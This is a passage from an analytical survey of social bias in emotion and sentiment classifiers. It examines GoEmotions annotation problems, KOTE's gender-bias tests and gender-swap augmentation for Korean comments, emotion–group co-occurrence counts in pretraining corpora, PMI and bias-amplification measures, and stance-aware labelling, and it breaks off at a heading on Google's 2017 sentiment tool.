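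The closest available measurement is an automated swap test in Giskard's *Report for SamLowe/roberta-base-go_emotions*. Replacing "god" with "allah" in 21 GoEmotions comments changed the model's predicted emotion in three. The prediction for "Oh my god. You actually asked reddit first?" went from surprise to anger. The other two changes were harmless, from excitement to joy and from amusement to gratitude. With only 21 comments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 36%, and Giskard's scan of the same model on other comments did not flag the religion swap. "Oh my allah" is also odd English, and the model's reaction to an exclamation is weak evidence of how it treats Muslims. These comments still contain the word "god", so the masking did not cover every religious word.

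*Gender Bias in BERT* (2023) used a design that would give a clearer answer. It removed gender terms from the training texts of sentiment classifiers, then tested the classifiers on texts with the terms swapped. The equivalent for GoEmotions would be to train one model with placeholders and another with the real religious terms, then run the same swap test on both. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, so it is plausible but not established that associations from pretraining survive in GoEmotions models.

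### American slang, Indian annotators

Demszky and colleagues hired 82 annotators, all from India. They defend this choice by citing a study which found that Indian and American English speakers judge emotions along largely the same dimensions. But that study used recordings of speech, and its finding may not apply to written comments, because a listener can hear anger in a voice without knowing any American slang.

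The comment "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO" is labelled as anger in GoEmotions, although American sports fans and gamers shout it when they are winning. To a reader who doesn't know the phrase, a swear word in capitals looks like rage. "daaaaaamn girl!" is also labelled as anger, although among friends it is usually a compliment. A model trained on such labels learns to treat swearing as a sign of anger, and "fucking" is among the five words most strongly associated with anger in GoEmotions. The model is then more likely to wrongly predict anger when people swear affectionately within their own group, a risk that is also relevant to the GoEmotions model's errors with AAVE.

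Both examples come from Surge AI, which sells data labelling and blames the errors on the annotators' English. It may be partly right, but the annotators also saw each comment without the conversation around it, and some Americans might have misread two words without that context.

A small experiment on sarcasm gives a better idea of the effect of culture. In *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016) asked two Indian linguists to label American tweets that Americans had already labelled. Each linguist agreed with the American labels on about 80% of the tweets, and the two agreed with each other on 86%. They took "Love going to work and being sent home after two hours" to be sincere, and did not recognise some athletes and public figures. Classifiers trained on their labels matched 74% of the American labels, compared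 with 80.5% for a classifier trained on American labels. The difference was not statistically significant, and the linguists, both over 50, may have known less American slang than the GoEmotions annotators did.

The choice of annotators may matter most for comments about social groups. In *D3CODE* (2024), people from several world regions judged whether comments were offensive, and they disagreed more about comments that mentioned social groups than about randomly chosen ones. Some comments would have received different labels if the annotators had come from a different region. Judging emotion is different from judging offensiveness, but someone who finds a comment about Muslims offensive is probably also more likely to see anger in it.

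### How many labels are wrong?

Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* shows why labelling errors are hard to count. Five annotators labelled the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third admiration, a fourth gratitude, and the fifth approval and desire. Only approval got two votes, so it became the sole label. Approval isn't exactly an error, but relief and gratitude are at least as plausible. Across the whole corpus, at least two annotators agreed on a label for 94% of comments, but at least three agreed for only 31%.

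The most informative check of the labels is by Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 500 GoEmotions comments, chosen to better represent rarer emotions. GPT-4 refused to label 14 and gave exactly the same labels as the corpus for 48. For the other 438, native speakers of American English compared the two sets of labels without knowing which was which, and preferred GPT-4's 66% of the time. They also rated both sets from 1 (totally inaccurate) to 7 (totally accurate). For the original labels, 25% of the ratings were 3 or lower, compared with 14% for GPT-4's.

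That does not mean a quarter of GoEmotions is wrong, because rare emotions may be harder to label and the raters often disagreed about which labels were better. Surge AI counted serious errors in a similar share of comments, 308 of 1,000 chosen at random, but the company has a commercial interest in finding fault with other people's labels.

Some labels may fit poorly because a short comment doesn't contain enough information. In *Context Unlocks Emotions*, Yang, Kommineni and colleagues (2023) took comments that GPT-4 had classified as unclear and asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well the text expressed its labelled emotion. The average ratings for nine labels ranged from 2.4 to 3.1. When GPT-4 added a sentence or two to suit the label, all nine averages rose.

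This can also hide a labelling mistake. "Maaaan, that woman is crazy! And the straightjacket type!" has the label admiration, and GPT-4 made the comment fit by adding praise for the woman's "unwavering dedication". A model trained on the rewritten comment would learn from a sentence that no Reddit user wrote, and the doubtful label would remain.

Correcting the labels is more direct. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), a language model revised 31 suspicious GoEmotions training comments, and the resulting classifier performed slightly better. The revision covered less than 0.1% of the training data, so the result is weak evidence of what a full correction would achieve.

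For social bias, the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. Random mistakes make a classifier less accurate for everyone, but if annotators regularly mistake one group's friendly swearing for anger, the classifier learns to do the same. These checks do not compare error rates between groups, so they cannot show how much of the mislabelling reflects this kind of bias.

### What careful collection can and cannot do

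Demszky and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems in a disclaimer. They name Reddit's user base, the word lists, their own possible unconscious bias in judging which comments were offensive, and the annotators' shared background. They write that all of these probably affect the labels and the precision and recall of any model trained on them.

The GoEmotions filters removed many openly hostile comments, and the placeholders stop a model from learning a different emotion for each masked religious term. These steps help, particularly with bias about the people a comment mentions, but bias about the people who write comments is harder to filter out. Capping the largest subreddits brings more communities into the corpus, but it cannot add writers who don't use Reddit. Filters also can't help annotators understand unfamiliar slang, though a more varied group of annotators would help with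 that. Even if every label were right, a model would keep the associations it learned in pretraining, so anyone who uses a GoEmotions model still has to test it with the real names of groups.

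## KOTE: gender discrimination measured and reduced in Korean online comments

Jeon and colleagues (2022) built KOTE (Korean Online Comments Emotions), a corpus of 50,000 comments, then checked it for gender discrimination and tried to reduce what they found. They describe this work in an appendix to *User Guide for KOTE*. They hid the gender words in real comments, inserted gender words into other comments, and finally retrained their model on a slightly altered corpus. The work concerns the people a comment mentions, not its writers.

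### Korean comments, Korean labels

A Korean classifier trained on a translation of GoEmotions may miss feelings that Korean speakers distinguish, because its labels were written for English. Jeon and colleagues instead derived KOTE's labels from Korean emotion words. They represented the words as embeddings, which place words with similar uses close together, and then clustered them. This produced 43 emotions, and they added a label for comments with no emotion. The list includes 비장함, a resolute solemnity, and 한심함, the feeling that someone is pathetic.

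*Decoding the Poetic Language of Emotion in Korean Modern Poetry* (Lim, Ji and Kim, 2025) reuses these labels and classifies 25 of the emotions as negative, 14 as positive and 4 as neutral. GoEmotions has 11 negative emotions and no label for contempt, so a KOTE model can label kinds of hostility that a GoEmotions model would have to classify as anger, annoyance or disgust.

The comments come from 12 platforms, and five annotators labelled each comment. Jeon and colleagues give the number of annotators as 3,048 in their abstract and 3,084 in the text. Either way, annotators labelled about 80 comments each on average, compared with more than 2,000 each for the 82 annotators of GoEmotions. One prejudiced annotator can therefore have little effect on KOTE's labels, but a prejudice that many annotators share will still affect them.

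For their classifier, Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned a Korean language model called KcELECTRA. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for KcELECTRA*, its developer, Junbum Lee, pretrained it from scratch on more than 180 million sentences from comments and replies under news articles on Naver, a large Korean web portal. The text dates from January 2019 to March 2021. The model therefore handles slang and typing errors well, but it learned Korean almost entirely from people commenting on the news.

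### Comments about women with the gender words hidden

Jeon and colleagues had collected far more comments than they labelled. Among the unlabelled comments, they found 53,000 with female words and 38,000 with male words. They drew 30,000 from each group, masked the gender words and ran their model on the masked comments. The model still rated the comments about women as more negative.

Because the gender words are hidden, the difference must come from the rest of the text. The simplest explanation is that Korean commenters write more harshly about women than about men. If so, a model's more negative scores for comments about women are at least partly correct.

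However, the model used for the measurement was trained on the same kind of comments. If its training texts often mention makeup in contemptuous remarks about women, it may give a negative score to "[blank] was putting on makeup on the subway", although the sentence only describes something the writer saw. People could check for this by labelling a few hundred of the masked comments without knowing which group each came from.

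The mix of platforms could also contribute. Suppose 40% of comments on a rough forum and 20% on a gentle one are negative, regardless of whom they are about. If two-thirds of the comments about women and one-third of those about men come from the rough forum, 33% of the comments about women will be negative, compared with 27% of those about men. Comments about women would still be negative more often, but a model trained on this data would partly be learning the difference between the forums.

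Human labels offer some independent support. For *KOLD* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2022), annotators labeled 40,429 comments from Naver news and YouTube for offensiveness and recorded which group a comment attacked, if any. Women were the target 1,129 times and men 591 times. Feminists were the most frequent target, at 1,483 times.

Part of this difference may only reflect how often people write about women. Female words were about 1.4 times as common as male words in the comments that Jeon and colleagues searched. If the same were true in KOLD, women would still attract about 1.4 times as many offensive comments per mention as men. This estimate is rough because Jeong and colleagues gathered their comments with keywords likely to turn up abuse, and different keywords could give a different ratio.

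KOLD also shows a limit of searching for gender words. In 55% of the offensive comments with an identifiable target group, annotators marked no words in the comment that referred to the target. Readers often had to identify the target from the headline or video title. A hostile comment such as "they should all stay at home" under an article about working mothers would not appear among the 53,000.

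### Gender words in place of random tokens

To measure the effect of the gender words alone, Jeon and colleagues inserted them into comments on many subjects. For each of the 44 labels, they took the 500 comments about which the model was most confident, 22,000 in all. In each comment, they replaced two random tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes, with female words or with male words.

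An English equivalent might start with "This phone broke after two days, what a waste of money." Replacing "phone" and "waste" with "woman" gives the female version, "This woman broke after two days, what a woman of money." The male version uses "man" in both places. Jeon and colleagues found that female words raised the scores for contempt, anger, disgust and irritation.

The sentences are ungrammatical, but equally so with "man" and "woman", so bad grammar alone should not bias the result toward either gender. The gender words go into comments about phones, films or the weather, so the result does not depend on what people usually write about women. An ordinary swap test on real comments could use only the few comments that already contain a gender word.

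The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Random replacement can delete the word that expressed the emotion, and a model may rely more on "woman" when little else in the sentence makes sense, so the measured bias could be larger than the bias in normal use. The 2018 competition systems also tended to show larger gender differences on sentences without emotion words.

The choice of very clear comments could have the opposite effect. The sigmoid curve is flat near probabilities of 0 and 1. If a female word adds 0.5 to z, the model's raw number for contempt, it raises a contempt probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but raises 0.05 only to 0.08 and 0.95 only to 0.97. A comment that the model confidently labels with gratitude probably starts with a contempt probability close to zero. On ambiguous comments, the same word could raise the probability much more, and more often past KOTE's threshold of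 0.3.

Jeon and colleagues chart their test results without significance tests. Chance is not a serious concern in the masking test, which has 30,000 comments per group. If about 30% of the comments in each group were negative, a gap of less than one percentage point would be statistically significant. The exact size of each gap would be more useful than a significance test.

The analysis also covers only women and men. *Pronoun Matters*, a benchmark from a Korean university that tests English emotion classifiers, uses 1,000 neutral sentences that differ only in whether they contain "he", "she" or "they". Replacing a gendered pronoun with "they" changed up to 7.7% of the predicted emotions, and some sentences labeled as anger with "she" were labeled as confusion or neutral with "they". Korean comments often have no pronoun, but a third version of each comment could use the neutral word 사람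 ("person"), which would help show whether female words raise contempt or male words lower it.

### One comment copied with the gender swapped

To reduce the gender discrimination, Jeon and colleagues used data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training texts. They copied 940 training comments that contained gender words, swapped the gender in the copies, and added them to the training data with the original labels.

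A sentence from the annotation guidelines of *K-HATERS* (2023), another corpus of Korean comments, can illustrate the procedure: "정말 참 한국 여자들 한심하다" ("Korean women are really pathetic"). Replacing 여자 (woman) with 남자 (man) gives "정말 참 한국 남자들 한심하다" ("Korean men are really pathetic"). Nothing else has to change, because Korean verbs and adjectives do not agree with gender.

If annotators had labelled the original with contempt and 한심함, the copy would carry the same labels. Without the copy, the model can reduce its training error by predicting more contempt for any comment that contains 여자. When the corpus contains both versions, the gender word no longer helps to predict the label in this pair, but 한심하다 ("is pathetic") still does. Training therefore shifts weight from the gender word to the insult.

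Jeon and colleagues tried swapping the comments once, twice and three times, and doubling worked best. More copies are not always better. If 40 of 100 comments about women and 20 of 100 comments about men are contemptuous, adding one swapped copy of each comment gives 200 comments about each gender, 60 of them contemptuous. With three copies, 25% of the comments about women and 35% of those about men are contemptuous, so the labelled data are now biased against men. A model whose pretraining already links women with contempt may need more than an exact balance, but too many copies would overcorrect.

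The augmented training reduced the difference between female and male words, but Jeon and colleagues tested this with the same gender words they had swapped in the training data. A model could learn to treat those words alike without changing how it treats other references to women. "Feminist", the most frequent target in KOLD, has no male counterpart to swap it with.

Words for relatives would be harder to swap than 여자 and 남자 because some also depend on the speaker's gender. A woman calls her older sister 언니 and her older brother 오빠, while a man calls his 누나 and 형. To change only the sibling's gender in a woman's comment, a program must replace 언니 with 오빠. If it used 형, it would also change the writer's apparent gender, and the test would mix bias about the person mentioned with bias about the writer.

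Swapping gendered words can produce nonsense in any language. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example "he has hot flashes because of menopause". In South Korea, where only men are conscripted, a young man's complaint about having to join the army becomes equally odd when "woman" replaces "man". The original label may also be wrong for the altered comment, since readers might see resentment in the original and confusion in the altered version.

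### What gender swapping costs

The remedy changed the KOTE model's average F1 by only 0.002, a difference that could come from random variation between training runs, so it had practically no effect on overall accuracy.

That figure is a poor measure of performance on comments that mention women or men, though. The 940 comments make up about 2% of the corpus. If gender words are as rare in the test comments, the model could get considerably worse at classifying the few that contain them without changing the average much. An F1 score for the gendered comments alone would show whether this happened.

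Ordinary test scores are also a poor measure of the benefit. Park, Shin and Fung (2018) point out in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* that a test set drawn from a biased corpus has the same bias. A model that links women with contempt may therefore score well on it.

Park and colleagues, whom Jeon and colleagues cite for the method, measured both its benefit and its drawback. They trained three kinds of neural network to recognise sexism, using 18,000 tweets that the corpus's creators had found by searching for terms such as "feminazi". Models trained on these tweets could classify "You are a good woman" as sexist. To measure the bias, they generated 576 pairs of sentences from templates. The sentences in each pair differed only in their gender words, and half of the vocabulary was offensive.

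The researchers added up how far each gender's error rate was from the overall rate. With two genders, this sum equals the gap between their error rates, because the overall rate lies between the two. They also calculated AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen abusive text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Network, before → after gender swapping | False negative gap | False positive gap | AUC on real tweets | AUC on template sentences |
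|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.305 → 0.164 | 0.263 → 0.104 | 0.906 → 0.898 | 0.635 → 0.676 |
| GRU | 0.301 → 0.044 | 0.254 → 0.040 | 0.887 → 0.879 | 0.633 → 0.657 |
| GRU with attention | 0.315 → 0.114 | 0.306 → 0.098 | 0.890 → 0.879 | 0.631 → 0.667 |

Gender swapping reduced the plain GRU's false positive gap from 25 percentage points to 4, while its AUC on real tweets fell by 0.008. The CNN had the same training data but kept a gap of 10 points, so a balanced corpus does not guarantee a balanced model. Although their errors became more equal, all three networks still performed badly on the template sentences, with an AUC below 0.7.

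Narrowing an accuracy gap between groups can reduce accuracy for the group that was better off. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), a classifier was right for 98.6% of male examples and 91.3% of female ones. After simple gender swapping, the gap shrank from 7.2 percentage points to 0.7, but neither group was above 96.3%. Accuracy rose by at least four points for female examples and fell by at least two for male ones.

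In the same study, a language model wrote the additional examples instead, and accuracy reached 100% for women and 98.1% for men. Both figures are higher than with simple swapping, but the 1.9-point gap is larger and now favours women. The perfect score suggests that the test was easy, so the advantage over swapping may be smaller on messier comments.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) notes that gender swapping is easy to apply, but that compiling the list of word pairs can take a lot of work when the texts are varied. The larger corpus also takes longer to train on. Neither was much of a burden for KOTE, which had only 940 comments to copy. Balancing KcELECTRA's pretraining text in the same way would mean processing over 180 million sentences, and the 940 copied comments are unlikely to undo everything the model learned from that text.

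### KOTE models and Korean corpora since 2022

KOTE's makers have published a trained model on Hugging Face as *kote_for_easygoing_people*. Users downloaded it 1,574 times in one month in early 2025. Its description file was empty, so users could not tell from it whether the training data included the swapped comments. In 2023 Spark NLP repackaged the model as *Korean ElectraForSequenceClassification Cased model (from searle-j)* for companies that process text at scale.

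Lim and colleagues trained a model on KOTE and then on 7,662 labelled lines and whole works of modern Korean poetry. It reached an F1 of 0.60 on the poems, while models trained only on general corpora reached 0.34. The training on poetry was not designed to remove an association between women and contempt that the model had learned from online comments.

Later Korean corpora would allow a more direct test of the KOTE model. *K-HATERS* has human ratings of how offensive a comment is towards each target. *Open Korean Corpora* (2020), a survey with later additions, lists it as the largest Korean corpus of offensive language, with about 192,000 news comments. *KoMultiText* (2023) has labels for gender bias and a five-step scale from hate to love. A researcher could take comments about women and men that people had rated as harmless and count how often the KOTE model assigns the label "contempt"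 in each group. Annotators would still have to check a sample for contempt, but the test would measure wrong labels on real comments, which neither of the KOTE tests does.

Researchers are using Korean emotion classifiers to study public debate. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026) applied a set of them to 292,136 Korean YouTube news videos and classified 36% as condemning others, compared with 26% of 105,761 American videos. If female words affect such a classifier as they did KOTE's, it will classify too many news videos about women as condemning others.

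Large language models can show a different gender stereotype in Korean. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude gave women higher scores than men for anxiety, fearfulness and sentimentality in a personality questionnaire. On one item about sentimentality, women averaged 3.74 and men 3.12, a difference of about one standard deviation. Claude attributed these feelings to women themselves, whereas the contempt and disgust in the KOTE test are attributed to people who write about women.

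## Counting which emotions go with which groups, from corpora to predictions

The KOTE tests examined a finished model, so they could not show whether it learned to link women with contempt during pretraining or from the labelled comments. In *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?*, Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues (2023) counted how often emotion words appear alongside words for a gender, race or religion in the texts used to train language models, then tested emotion classifiers built from those models. The journal version is *Understanding latent affective bias in large pre-trained neural language models* (2024). All of this work concerns the people a text mentions.

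### Emotion words and group words in one sentence

Kadan and colleagues compiled 735 words for anger, fear, joy and sadness, and about 1,000 terms for three gender groups, two racial groups and three religions. Their program checks each sentence in a corpus for emotion words and group terms that appear together. For example, a sentence containing both "happy" and "wife" adds one match for joy with female terms. They then calculated each emotion's share of a group's matches. If 134 of 1,000 matches for female terms are with anger words, anger's share is 13.4%.

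They applied this to English Wikipedia, a collection of books, samples of two web collections (WebText and C4), and the 10,030 labelled tweets from the 2018 competition. The table gives some of the shares, in percent.

| Emotion and group terms | Wikipedia | Books | WebText | C4 | Labelled tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, male | 12.1 | 17.6 | 14.1 | 9.3 | 22.4 |
| Anger, female | 13.4 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 9.1 | 24.6 |
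| Anger, non-binary | 14.3 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 6.0 | no matches |
| Joy, male | 40.8 | 41.1 | 44.3 | 57.8 | 33.5 |
| Joy, female | 40.8 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 61.3 | 30.8 |
| Anger, European American | 10.4 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 22.6 |
| Anger, African American | 10.7 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 7.7 | 52.2 |
| Fear, Christian | 9.8 | 14.7 | 16.7 | 9.3 | 36.8 |
| Fear, Muslim | 17.0 | 21.4 | 36.0 | 23.1 | 62.2 |
| Joy, Christian | 51.9 | 51.1 | 47.5 | 68.1 | 27.0 |
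| Joy, Muslim | 36.5 | 44.5 | 25.1 | 44.3 | 12.2 |

The counts only partly support Kadan and colleagues' conclusion that anger mostly goes with non-binary and female terms, and joy with male ones. Anger's share is higher for female than for male terms in Wikipedia and the tweets, but lower in the books and C4. In C4, joy's share is also higher for female terms. Fear is more consistent, with its share highest for non-binary terms in all four large corpora. In Wikipedia, it is 21% for non-binary terms and 13% for male terms.

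The racial differences are small in the large corpora and very large in the tweets. However, the percentages for African American terms in the tweets are consistent with a total of only 46 matches, 24 of them with anger. The religious differences are large, and in every corpus Muslim terms have a larger share of fear and a smaller share of joy than Christian terms.

The word lists explain some of this. The Muslim terms include "jihadist", "Taliban" and "ISIS", and the fear words include "terror", so any report on terrorism can add to the count linking Muslims with fear. The Christian terms include "Easter", so every "Happy Easter" adds to the count linking Christians with joy. "God" is listed as a male term, "great" as a joy word and "terrific" as a fear word. The African American terms include "black", which is often just a colour. The non-binary list consists mostly of biological, dated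 or insulting words, such as "hermaphrodite", "castrated" and "pansy", and lacks the word "non-binary" itself, so we can learn little from its results about how people write about non-binary people.

Still, language models train on these sentences, and a model can learn from reports on terrorism to associate "Muslim" with fear. The counts are better evidence of what a model might learn than of what writers feel.

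### From counts to a fair comparison

A raw count depends on how common each word or label is. Suppose that of 1,000 comments, 100 are angry, 50 mention women and 10 do both. If anger had nothing to do with mentioning women, 10% of the 50 comments about women would be angry, which is 5. The actual number is twice that. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio:

PMI = log₂ [p(angry, women) / (p(angry) × p(women))] = log₂ [0.01 / (0.10 × 0.05)] = log₂ 2 = 1 bit

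A PMI of zero means a word and a group occur together as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often than that. A high PMI is not always a sign of bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) gives the example of "pregnant", which should have a high PMI with women, while "intelligent" should have a PMI near zero with every gender.

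Two groups can be compared by subtracting one PMI from the other. Suppose another 100 comments mention men and 8 of them are angry. We would expect 10 by chance, so the PMI is −0.32 and the difference between the groups is 1.32 bits. This difference corresponds to a ratio of 2.5, because 20% of the comments about women are angry and 8% of those about men are.

*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) proposes this difference as a measure of bias and shows that an odds ratio approximates it. Here the odds of anger are 10 to 40 for women and 8 to 92 for men, which gives an odds ratio of 2.9. With only 18 angry comments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 7.8, so the true difference could be slight or large.

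Rare combinations can produce extreme PMI values. If chance predicts 0.1 comments with a given combination and one is found, the PMI is 3.3 bits. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) therefore leaves out words that occur with a group term fewer than three times.

PMI also works on a model's output. Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, applied it to an image classifier's predicted labels, so they did not need correct labels. They recommend a normalised version, which divides PMI by −log₂ p(angry, women) and lies between −1 and 1. In the example, the normalised value is 1/6.64, or 0.15. The same calculation would work for an emotion classifier, though it could not show whether the predictions were right.

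The percentages in the study by Kadan and colleagues can also be compared as ratios. In WebText, fear's share is 36.0% for Muslim terms and 16.7% for Christian terms, a ratio of 2.2, or 1.1 bits. In Wikipedia, the difference in anger between women and men is only 0.15 bits. This comparison still has a weakness because each group's shares must add up to 100%. More "Happy Easter" messages would reduce the Christian share of fear even if just as many frightening sentences mentioned Christians. Including sentences without emotion words in the totals would solve this.

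### Four classifiers, three sets of paired sentences

For the second stage, Kadan and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models (BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5) on 8,566 of the tweets. The classifiers have no neutral label, so they label every sentence as anger, fear, joy or sadness, even if it expresses no emotion.

Kadan and colleagues ran swap tests with three sets of sentences. Two are built from templates, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, used without its neutral sentences, and BITS, which also has non-binary terms. The third, CrowS-Pairs, contains stereotypes written by crowd workers. The researchers edited its pairs so that the two sentences in each differed only in the group mentioned. CrowS-Pairs was their only source of sentences about religion, with 104 for each of the three faiths.

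In one pair, a classifier predicted joy for "Men know how to drive" and fear for "Women know how to drive". In another, about Tasha falling in love with a man's looks, the prediction changed from joy to fear when the man was Muslim instead of Christian. Sometimes only the score changed, as when "He eventually wants to become a doctor" scored 0.70 for joy and the same sentence with "she" scored 0.51. These examples are illustrations the researchers chose, so they don't show how common such changes are.

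To measure changes in the predicted emotion, Kadan and colleagues divided the lower of two groups' rates by the higher and counted any ratio below 0.8 as bias. If a model predicts joy for 20 Christian sentences and 12 Muslim ones, the ratio is 0.6. Across the four models, 21 of 48 religious comparisons fell below 0.8, compared with 5 of 128 for gender and race. T5 had the most ratios below 0.8, with ten, and XLNet had the fewest, with two.

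All 26 came from CrowS-Pairs. Its sentences are more varied than templates, which may make bias easier to detect, but some of the religious results depend on very few predictions. T5's ratios for joy are consistent with counts as low as 8, 5 and 3 sentences. Swapping the group in a stereotype can also change the sentence's meaning. "Joe loved fried chicken because he's black" was labelled sadness, while the version with "white" was labelled joy. Many readers would recognise a racist cliché only in the first, so predicting different emotions for the two is not clearly a mistake.

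Differences in scores were more widespread. Kadan and colleagues call these scores intensities, but each one is the probability of the model's chosen emotion, which is closer to confidence. Of 176 comparisons, 77 were significant at the 5% level; chance alone would produce about nine. Every model had significant differences for gender, race and religion, except that T5 had none between Christians and Muslims for any of the four emotions. The average size of a difference ranged from almost zero to 0.18.

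### Do the counts predict the models' bias?

Kadan and colleagues point to several matches between the corpora and the models. For example, WebText, which comes from GPT-2's pretraining text, links Muslims with fear, and GPT-2 gives higher fear scores to sentences about Muslims. They treat such matches as hints and did not test the relationship formally. There are also exceptions, such as T5, which gave Muslims and Christians almost the same fear scores. In C4, which T5 was trained on, fear's share is 23% for Muslim terms and 9% for Christian ones.

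A rough check is to count how often the models' significant differences match the direction of the imbalances in the tweets, which all four models had in common. For race, 21 of 24 differences match. Sentences about African Americans mostly scored higher for anger and sadness, and those about European Americans higher for fear and joy. For women and men, only 10 of 22 match. In all eight significant differences in sadness, the score was higher for men, although sadness was slightly more common with female terms in the tweets.

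This fits the size of the imbalances, since anger's share in the tweets differed by 30 percentage points between the racial groups and by only 2 between women and men. A large imbalance in a labelled corpus is therefore a useful warning of bias in a model trained on it, but a small one is a poor guide to what the model will do.

The imbalance doesn't prove that the tweets caused the racial pattern. It rests on about 46 matches, and many of the test results come from the same sentences. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also found that racially associated names barely affected a word-based model trained on tweets from the same competition. Training each model twice, once on the original tweets and once on a balanced version, would show much more clearly whether the tweets are the cause.

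### When a model exaggerates the corpus

Bias amplification, which Shah and colleagues call overamplification, is the skew in a model's predictions minus the skew in its training corpus. Suppose a corpus has 300 angry comments that mention either women or men, and 180 of them (60%) mention women. A model trained on this corpus then labels 250 new comments from the same source as angry, and 175 of them (70%) mention women. The amplification is 10 percentage points.

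A classifier can amplify a difference between groups because it has to choose one label for each comment. Suppose 60 of 100 ambiguous comments about women are angry, and 40 of 100 about men. If the model can't tell the angry comments from the others, its best guess is "angry" for every comment about women and "not angry" for every comment about men, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 100.

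*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the measure for models that describe photographs. Women were the cooks in 66% of the training images of cooking and in 84% of the model's predictions. Amplification averaged 5 percentage points across all activities and 7 points for those that were already strongly skewed.

In controlled experiments with images, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that models amplified bias mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the category they were supposed to predict. This is a concern for emotion classifiers because the word "women" is easy to detect, while recognising anger may require detecting sarcasm.

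The simple measure can mislead when one group appears more often overall. If 70% of all comments in a corpus mention women but only 60% of the angry ones do, the corpus links anger more with men. A model whose predictions raise the 60% to 65% has reduced the imbalance, but the formula records 5 points of amplification. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) describes a later version that corrects this. It also notes that removing amplification only brings a model's bias back to the level of its training data, so a model that copies a prejudiced corpus exactly gets a perfect score.

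Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of amplification for an emotion or sentiment classifier. Kadan and colleagues measured corpora by word counts and models by their scores on unrelated sentences, so their study can't provide one. The closest evidence comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad. The spread of gender differences in their word-based model was between 0.09 and 0.2, depending on the emotion, compared with 0.57 in one competing system. But this compares two systems rather than a system with its corpus.

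### Hostility towards a group, or anger on its behalf

The main objection to treating any of these counts as evidence of bias is that commenters may really be more hostile to some groups than to others.

Checking this requires labels for what each comment expresses about the group. In *Us vs. Them*, Huguet Cabot, Abadi and colleagues (2021) collected such labels for about 6,850 Reddit comments. Every comment mentions immigrants, refugees, Muslims, Jews, liberals or conservatives, and replies to a news article about the same group. Annotators marked each comment as supportive, neutral, critical or discriminatory towards the group, then chose from 12 emotions the writer might feel towards it.

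The emotions differ between groups. Annotators found fear in 26% of the comments about Muslims and 8% of those about Jews, compared with 17% overall. The PMI between fear and the group is 0.65 bits for Muslims and −1.0 for Jews. Contempt was most common in comments about conservatives (48%), and sympathy was most common in comments about refugees (24%). A classifier that found fear equally often in comments about Muslims and Jews would mislabel some of these comments.

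Huguet Cabot and colleagues deliberately sampled periods when people were discussing each group, so the figures do not describe Reddit as a whole. For Muslims, these periods included the debate over Donald Trump's travel ban. For Jews, they included the weeks around the 2018 Pittsburgh synagogue shooting, which probably increased sympathy.

The attitude labels make it possible to compare comments that express the same attitude towards different groups. Suppose a classifier predicts anger for 40% of comments about Muslims and 25% of those about Jews. Suppose also that half of the comments about Muslims are discriminatory, compared with an eighth of those about Jews, and the rest are supportive. If the classifier predicts anger for 60% of discriminatory comments and 20% of supportive ones, regardless of the group, the difference in attitudes could explain the whole gap. But if it predicts anger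 for 30% of supportive comments about Muslims and 20% of supportive comments about Jews, hostility towards the groups can't explain that difference.

A classifier that predicts anger in comments about a group still might not be biased, because people who support the group can be furious with someone else. One commenter asked, "You proud of yourselves, making 3 year olds represent themselves in immigration court?" The annotators marked the comment as supportive of immigrants, with sympathy as the emotion towards them. Its label was 0.02 on a scale from 0 (supportive) to 1 (discriminatory), but the model that Huguet Cabot and colleagues trained gave it 0.77. An ordinary emotion classifier would be right to label this comment as angry, but it would be a mistake to count that as anger at immigrants.

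Govindarajan, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *How people talk about each other*, studied 3,033 tweets in which a member of the US Congress mentions one other member. Annotators labelled the emotion towards the person mentioned, not the tweet's overall emotion. A tweet about a colleague's death, for instance, can be sad overall and still express admiration for the colleague. Anger made up 15.1% of the labels on tweets about members of the other party and 1.0% of those on tweets about members of the writer's own party, counting "no emotion" as a label.

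Three accounts, all belonging to Speakers of the House, received 64% of that anger, although they appeared in only 12% of the tweets. A few prominent people can likewise skew the emotion counts for a religion or an ethnic group, and a model may then associate the emotion with everyone in the group.

Govindarajan and colleagues also replaced the name of the person mentioned with "@Doe", so that annotators' knowledge of that person's party would not influence the labels. The annotation questions for *Us vs. Them* named the group, so annotators who expected hostility towards Muslims could have read it into both the attitude and the emotion. Comparing comments with the same attitude label would not reveal this error. Hiding the group's name would reduce the risk but not remove it.

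## Ready-made sentiment tools: Google's apology of 2017 and two later audits

Many companies and researchers get sentiment scores for comments from a cloud service or a free software package instead of training their own model, and they use the scores unchanged. If such a tool rates the name of a group as negative, the products and studies built on it repeat the error, and most users cannot retrain the tool.

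### Google's score for "I'm homosexual"

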